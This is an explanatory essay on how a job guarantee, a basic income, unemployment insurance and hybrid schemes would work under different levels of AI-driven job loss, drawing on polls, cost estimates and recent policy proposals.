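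The survey covered a group that most polls miss and offered interviews in five languages, but only 17% of the eligible people interviewers reached took part. Unemployed people are also likely to favour help for the unemployed more than the general public does. In a 2016 European survey, 46% of Austrians supported a basic income.

### What Americans tell pollsters

American polls have found majorities for both proposals too. In Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, 65% favoured and 23% opposed a federal programme to guarantee a job to any American who wanted one, paid for by a 5% income tax increase on people earning over $200,000. In a parallel group asked about a tax on incomes over $1 million instead, support was 75%.

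The more popular tax would raise much less money at the same rate. Jobs at $25 an hour for the officially unemployed alone would cost $530 billion a year, and even a 5% tax on all income above $200,000 would probably raise only about half of that. The tax in the question could not pay for the programme that respondents approved.

Standing criticised a very similar question from 2018, in which 52% supported a job guarantee for people who "can't find employment in the private sector", paid for by the same 5% tax on the same incomes. He thought this support was low, given that the wording made clear to most people that they would not have to pay and suggested that the unemployed had no alternative. Support was 13 points higher in the later poll, but the pollsters and some of the wording were different, so the rise may not reflect a change of opinion.

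*Americans (Still) Support a Federal Jobs Guarantee*, published in April 2026 by Jacobin, a socialist magazine that favours the policy, reports that nine polls since 2018 found average support of 59%, ranging from 46% to 74% depending on the wording. Questions that mentioned guaranteed health care or a high minimum wage, both of which are in Pressley's resolution, found less support than those that stressed the benefits to individuals and society.

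A basic income can also poll well when the question says that someone else will pay. *AI-Driven Job Loss Is Coming*, a Western Journal opinion piece by two opponents of basic income at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, reports the institute's poll with Rasmussen Reports. In it, 62% of voters, including 60% of conservatives, supported taxing technology companies to give every American a basic income. The question presented the payment as a response to job losses from AI. By contrast, when the Pew Research Center asked in 2020 about $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, without mentioning such a tax, 45% were in favour and 54% against.

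Most of these polls ask about one policy at a time, which lets people support both. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-leaning polling firm, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work, and to choose between a job guarantee and a basic income. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, reports that they preferred the job guarantee. He takes this as evidence that people value the dignity and purpose of a job even when they don't need the income. Even among the young, fewer than 30% welcomed the idea of machines leaving them free to pursue their own interests. But middle-aged people were close to evenly split, and those who had voted for both Biden in 2020 and Kamala Harris in 2024 leaned towards a basic income.

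The Blue Rose respondents also wanted the public to share in the profits of AI companies, and many thought every citizen should own an equal share of the machines. Paying out those profits equally would amount to a basic income, so the same people may accept an unconditional payment if they see it as a return on something they own.

Voters can be much less supportive of a proposal when it might become law. In June 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a basic income. Campaigners had suggested 2,500 francs a month and had largely left it to parliament to decide how to fund it. No job guarantee has yet faced a similar national vote.

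## How each would work if job loss were temporary, lasting or nearly total

Whether jobs or cash would help more depends on how much work AI takes over and for how long, and forecasters disagree about both. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) describes two camps that dismiss each other's predictions. One expects AI to move people gradually between jobs and tends to favor retraining. The other expects AI to hollow out the working class within a decade and tends to favor a basic income.

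In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) quantify possible outcomes for the United States up to 2030. In their mildest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers implied that cognitive employment would fall by 4%.

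### A burst of job loss followed by new jobs

Suppose 1,000 office workers in one city lose their jobs at the start of January, and other employers hire 50 of them at the end of each month. The last 50 wait 20 months, and the average wait is 10.5 months.

A job guarantee suits this case well. The workers could take public jobs straight away and leave as private employers hired them, as Minsky intended, at a rate of 50 a month. If all 1,000 joined, the programme would cost about $66 million before savings, at the earlier figure of $75,000 a year per job. The city would get 875 years of full-time work.

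But officials would have to find 1,000 useful tasks within weeks and end them all within 20 months. Clearing trails or insulating schools can stop when the workers leave, but home care can't. A 40-hour week would also leave little time for interviews or a course, so many displaced professionals would need part-time posts. And a full-time participant earning $25 an hour whose best private offer was $48,000 would lose $4,000 a year by accepting it.

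A basic income of $1,000 a month would reach the 1,000 workers without anyone filing a claim, but it would replace a fifth of a $60,000 salary. Replacing half the salary would require paying every adult in the country $2,500 a month, or about $8 trillion a year. Marinescu (2025) concludes in *Resilient by Design* that if AI raises unemployment only briefly, governments should focus on insuring workers against lost income and helping them change jobs.

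### Unemployment insurance instead of either

Some economists would therefore improve unemployment insurance and otherwise keep the existing welfare state. American benefits usually last 26 weeks, so in the example they would cover only half of the months people spend out of work. Benefits lasting a year would cover 83%. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) calls unemployment insurance "the most direct, tested, and rapidly scalable" way to support displaced workers. It suggests that longer benefits should start automatically when unemployment is high, on the same terms in every state. It cites research showing that extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work in the Great Recession and the pandemic, and that households cut spending sharply when benefits run out.

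The case for targeting is strong while most people have jobs. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, say that existing programmes get money to the neediest more efficiently than a payment to everyone would. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, wage insurance and severance pay reduce excessive automation, but a basic income does not. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take a worse job. If the accountant accepted $45,000 and the scheme covered half the loss, it would add $7,500 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that such a scheme paid for itself through lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by the Brookings Institution, sets out a costed insurance scheme for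 workers displaced by AI.

Unemployment insurance helps beginners least, though they seem to have lost most from AI so far, because people who have never held a job usually can't claim it. States also run it on old computer systems and took months to pay emergency extensions during the pandemic. Governments can fix both problems, but it is harder to fix the fact that insurance assumes people will find another job. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would need other policies as well. Better insurance is probably the cheapest good answer for the 1,000 office workers, but the payments would run out in a town where the jobs did not come back.

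### A lasting shortage in some places and occupations

Now suppose an insurance company automates its claims centre in a town of 10,000 adults. The town loses 2,000 jobs, and new employers create 500. The other 1,500 people have no private work unless they move, and their experience handling claims is worth little anywhere.

Guaranteed jobs for all of them would cost about $112 million a year, with no end date. The programme would become one of the town's largest employers, and few people would leave it when the national economy improved. It would do little to steady spending or wages, but it could still help people a lot, as the French territories and the Marienthal pilot helped those whom employers had passed over. Care could provide some of the work. FitzRoy and Jin (2017), in *Basic Income and a Public Job Offer*, report that more than a million people in Britain were not getting the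 help with daily tasks that they needed to stay in their own homes. Moving them all into care homes would have cost about £45 billion. INET Oxford, a research institute that published a briefing on the Marienthal pilot, also suggests care, along with work on the green transition.

A job guarantee that covered only struggling areas would hold people in places with poor prospects, since anyone who left would lose the job. A national guarantee would make moving safer, because a family could count on public work in the new city while looking for something better.

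A basic income of $12,000 would bring the town $120 million a year, slightly more than the guarantee's gross cost. Only $18 million of that would go to the people without private work. The rest would go to their neighbours, and those with jobs would pay some or all of it back in tax. The payments would keep some shops open and would continue for anyone who moved away. But a 55-year-old claims clerk who couldn't move would have an income well below the poverty line and little chance of adding to it.

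In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner conclude that the two policies suit different people and that a country should have both. A basic income would give everyone an income floor and strengthen their position with employers, welfare officials and partners they might want to leave. Guaranteed jobs would serve people, above all the long-term unemployed, who lack the company, routine and recognition that cash alone does not reliably provide. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests largely on the German cash trial and the Marienthal pilot, which had very different participants from each other, and no trial has offered the same people both policies.

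### A modest payment plus a public job

FitzRoy and Jin, economists at the University of St Andrews, outlined how Britain might combine the two policies. Every adult would receive £6,000 a year and pay 33.3% tax on all income, including that payment, up to the point where higher rates begin. Local councils would offer full-time work at £12,000 a year, compared with the roughly £16,000 that a private job at the legal minimum wage was due to pay by 2020.

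| Single adult, full year | Before tax | After tax |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income only | £6,000 | £4,000 |
| Basic income and a public job | £18,000 | £12,000 |
| Basic income and a minimum-wage private job | £22,000 | about £14,700 |

The poverty line for a single adult was £10,080. The basic income alone would leave someone far below it, a public job would lift them above it, and private work would still pay better. For two unemployed parents with two young children, the basic incomes would total £16,000, below their poverty line of £21,000. If one parent took a public job, the family would have £24,000.

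Each part covers people the other misses. The payment would reach unpaid carers, self-employed people with low earnings, and anyone who could not or would not take the job. Councils could suspend workers who persistently refused to do the work, because the payment would keep them from destitution. The jobs would help people who want to work and cannot live on £4,000.

The low public wage keeps the plan affordable because few people would have a reason to leave private jobs. It would also do much less for the low-paid than Ayanna Pressley's $25 an hour, because private employers would have to match only three-quarters of the legal minimum. FitzRoy and Jin estimate that two million full-time public jobs would cost £16 billion a year in wages after tax, excluding administration, but they admit they don't know how many people would apply. For the basic income, they calculate that ending most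 cash benefits except pensions and taxing income from the first pound would raise about £20 billion more than the payments cost. They would also keep housing and disability benefits for people who now get more than the basic income, and it isn't clear that £20 billion would cover them.

### AI that can do almost all paid work

Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant when machines can do any job for less than it costs to keep a person alive. To estimate how long this could take, they assume that replacing the most difficult kind of human work costs $1 billion at first, that a person can survive on $1,000, and that the cost of the machines halves every two years. The machines' cost would fall to about $1,000 after 20 halvings, or 40 years. If it halved every six months, this would take ten years.

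A few tasks that only people can do would not prevent this. If somebody had to switch the machines on each morning, that worker would be essential, but competition for the job would push its wage down to almost nothing. Trammell and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, point out that people who reached that stage with little savings could not support themselves.

The case for a basic income is strongest if job loss is nearly total. Nearly everyone would need support, so the government would save little by limiting payments to the neediest, and officials would find income from capital much harder to check than wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a basic income as expensive and possibly harmful to productivity, but says some form of it may become necessary if machines do all or nearly all work. It also says that a payment fixed in money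 terms would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy.

Korinek and Juelfs would start a small basic income now and tie it to the part of national income that does not come from work. Paying every American adult $100 a month would cost $324 billion a year, or about 2.5% of that income, if labour receives 60% of a $32 trillion economy. If output then grew by half and labour's share fell to 45%, as in the extreme scenario for 2030, the payment would double to about $206 a month, still far too little to live on. At the same 2.5%, it would reach $13,500 a year only when the economy was five times its present size and labour's share had fallen to 10%. If people lost their wages long before then, Congress would have to raise the percentage.

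### What a guaranteed job would mean

Michael Lewis, who teaches social work at Hunter College in New York, would support both policies if the country could afford them. If he had to choose, he would take the basic income, because he puts access to the means of survival before the right to sell one's labour. The job guarantee's pool of workers assumes that private employers will eventually hire people back. Lewis asks its supporters whether, if that doesn't happen, the government would "indefinitely hire all those who've lost their jobs to machines".

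A job guarantee is even harder to justify if machines can do the public work too. Suppose a guaranteed gardener costs $75,000 a year, of which $62,000 is pay and benefits, and a robot can look after the same park for $5,000. The government could use the robot, give the gardener the $62,000 and save $8,000, and the gardener would have the year free. If it kept the gardener at work, it would spend the extra $8,000 only to preserve the job. If it invented another task to avoid this comparison, the gardener would know that nobody needed it done. This is the most serious objection to a job guarantee, and it applies to every task a machine can do as well and more cheaply.

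Supporters can answer that people want some work to be done by a person. Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They think these jobs would survive only if customers could tell a person from a machine, preferred the person even when the machine did better, and had enough income to pay. A public programme would help with two of these conditions, because the government could pay the wages and certify that the worker was human, but it could not make people prefer a human. Patients may well choose a machine that diagnoses more accurately, while a lonely widower may want a human visitor who has a life of their own to talk about.

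How many jobs this would create depends on what people want, but we can make a rough estimate. The United States has about 60 million people over 65. Giving each of them four hours of company a week would take 8 million workers on 30-hour weeks. Doubling the number of public school teachers would add about 3 million, for a total of 11 million jobs in a labour force of 170 million. Childcare, local projects, sport and the arts would add more, but probably not enough for everyone to work full time.

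Private employers might provide many of these jobs. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek expects the price of machine-made goods to keep falling and the "human touch" to become the scarce part of the economy. People who could afford it would spend more of their income on human company and teaching. The government would pay for visits and lessons for everyone else, which is closer to ordinary public services than to a job guarantee.

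Shorter hours would spread the remaining work among more people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends using the gains from AI to fund socially valuable jobs, because a basic income risks a "meaning vacuum", and it also lists shorter working time. At 15 hours a week, the 11 million jobs would become 22 million. Sharing work can succeed in a slump, as it did in Germany after the 2008 crash. FitzRoy and Jin report that German output fell by nearly 7% while unemployment rose by only half a percentage point, because firms shortened the working week and benefits replaced most of the lost pay. But those firms expected to need their staff again, and sharing work would not be possible where machines do it for less than a person needs to live on.

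Korinek and Juelfs also ask when work is worth supporting for its own sake. Someone who enjoys a job can keep doing it on a basic income, even for no pay, so enjoyment alone doesn't justify a subsidy. They find two reasons that do. Work can benefit other people, for instance by keeping a society stable, and workers can misjudge what it does for them. In simplified form, the right subsidy per hour is

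*s* = *e* + (*b* − *b̂*),

where *e* is the value of the work to other people beyond what it produces, *b* is what the worker really gets from it besides pay, and *b̂* is what the worker thinks they get, all in dollars. If an hour of work is worth $4 to others, and a lonely person gets $5 of benefit from it but notices only $2, the subsidy should be $7. If another worker gets $5 from the job but imagines $10, and would be happier at home with the children, the formula gives −$1, which is a small tax on work.

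The formula shows what a government would need to know, but nobody can measure *b* − *b̂* for each person, and people disagree about *e*. Korinek and Juelfs also note that unemployment makes people miserable while retirement on average makes them happier, so much of the harm may come from what society thinks of people without jobs. They would support jobs for those who want them during the transition, and in the long run rely on a basic income and on new customs that provide company and purpose. That seems right if paid work disappears over a generation, but someone would still have to organise the company and purpose, just as the refugees who were willing to work for nothing could do so only because the researchers had a task for them.

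### Who controls the payment

Gene Sperling objects that a basic income accepts lasting joblessness instead of fighting it. That objection is weaker if there is hardly any work to restore, but people would still lose bargaining power. Workers today can cut their employer's output by striking. If machines produced nearly everything, a strike would stop very little, and people would depend on whoever set the payment.

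A government can quickly cut even a popular payment. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for the yearly dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Most Alaskans also had wages, but a government that paid nearly everyone's whole income could punish a region or a group of critics by changing the rules on who qualifies.

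The objection applies to guaranteed jobs too, because the same government would set the wage and could dismiss the workers. Workers the public needed, such as carers, would have some leverage because they could strike, but they would lose it once robots could do their work.

People in countries without large AI companies would be even more dependent, because they could not vote out the governments that taxed the profits. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that paying every person in the world just $100 a year would cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021.

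Owning investments gives people more security than an income that depends on a yearly vote, because officials would find it harder to take away shares in someone's own name than to trim next year's payment. Anthropic wants the government to extend the investment accounts that the government now opens for newborns, first to young adults and the workers most exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies. But they grow slowly, as Anthropic acknowledges. At 7% a year, $5,000 becomes about $9,800 after ten years, which is less than one year of a $1,000 monthly payment. Owners may also spend the money on rent and have none left when they need it most.

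### Plans that change with unemployment

Several recent plans do not depend on one forecast. Marinescu, who co-wrote the study of Alaska's dividend, proposes running two programmes together. "AI Adjustment Insurance" would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. A small "Digital Dividend", paid to everyone from a tax on the digital sector, would grow if jobs became scarce across the whole economy. Officials would then already have a working payment system for sending larger sums. Her plan has no public jobs, so it offers less to people like the claims clerk in the middle case.

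Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Income | Work |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts; wage insurance | Training grants; tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance; monthly payments to people who have used it up or never qualified | Higher payments for people who take jobs in care, education and other fields short of staff |
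| Above historical peaks | Benefits that move towards one common level; possibly a basic income or a public fund of AI shares | Much more public spending on work with people and communities |

Anthropic does not propose a job guarantee at any stage, and it names a basic income only as one candidate for further study. Its proposed public spending on human work is partly meant to keep "paid work available for those who want it". A job guarantee has the same aim but also gives people a right to a job. Anthropic warns that tax credits for keeping staff make sense in a short shock but could do harm in a lasting one, by tying people's incomes to jobs that are disappearing.

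Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how soon governments tax it. The company says it is ready to pay its fair share, and at 10% unemployment it would support rules to slow displacement if they covered every firm. But it mentions a levy on AI use only as a possible source of revenue for the worst case, whereas Greg Casar's bill would start taxing AI companies with unemployment at its current level. Anthropic also doesn't specify which historical peak in unemployment it means. The rate reached 14.8% in April 2020 and 24.9% in the Great Depression, a difference of millions of unemployed people.

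Google DeepMind opened a policy institute in September 2026, with subjects ranging from safety to giving everyone a stake in growth driven by AI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). In *Economic Policy for AGI*, published there, Jacobs and Imas (2026) compare eleven policies for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. They judge each policy by its effects on people's welfare and resilience, whether it gives people agency and democratic power, how well it would last across different futures, and how feasible it is. Agency matters most for a basic income, which could score well on welfare and still leave people dependent on whoever pays it.

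A DeepMind research paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated system of several software agents to assess 24 policies. It recommends a phased plan built around a negative income tax, with targeted industrial policy. A negative income tax suits an uncertain future because payments rise automatically as earnings fall. It works less well when job loss is nearly total, because most income then comes from capital and is harder for the tax office to detect.

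Temporary and lasting job loss look alike at first, which is a problem for any plan that waits for a trigger. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and took six years to fall to 5%, and nobody could be sure in 2010 that the jobs would return. The unemployment rate can also miss the damage, as it may be doing now. Anthropic therefore wants governments to track labour force participation, wages and labour's share of income as well.

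Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) conclude that policies that work well in every scenario would be especially valuable. Two examples would be a system that can pay every adult within weeks and a list of local projects with supervisors ready to run them. Both would cost little compared with a full programme, but a government that waited until it needed them would then take years to build them.
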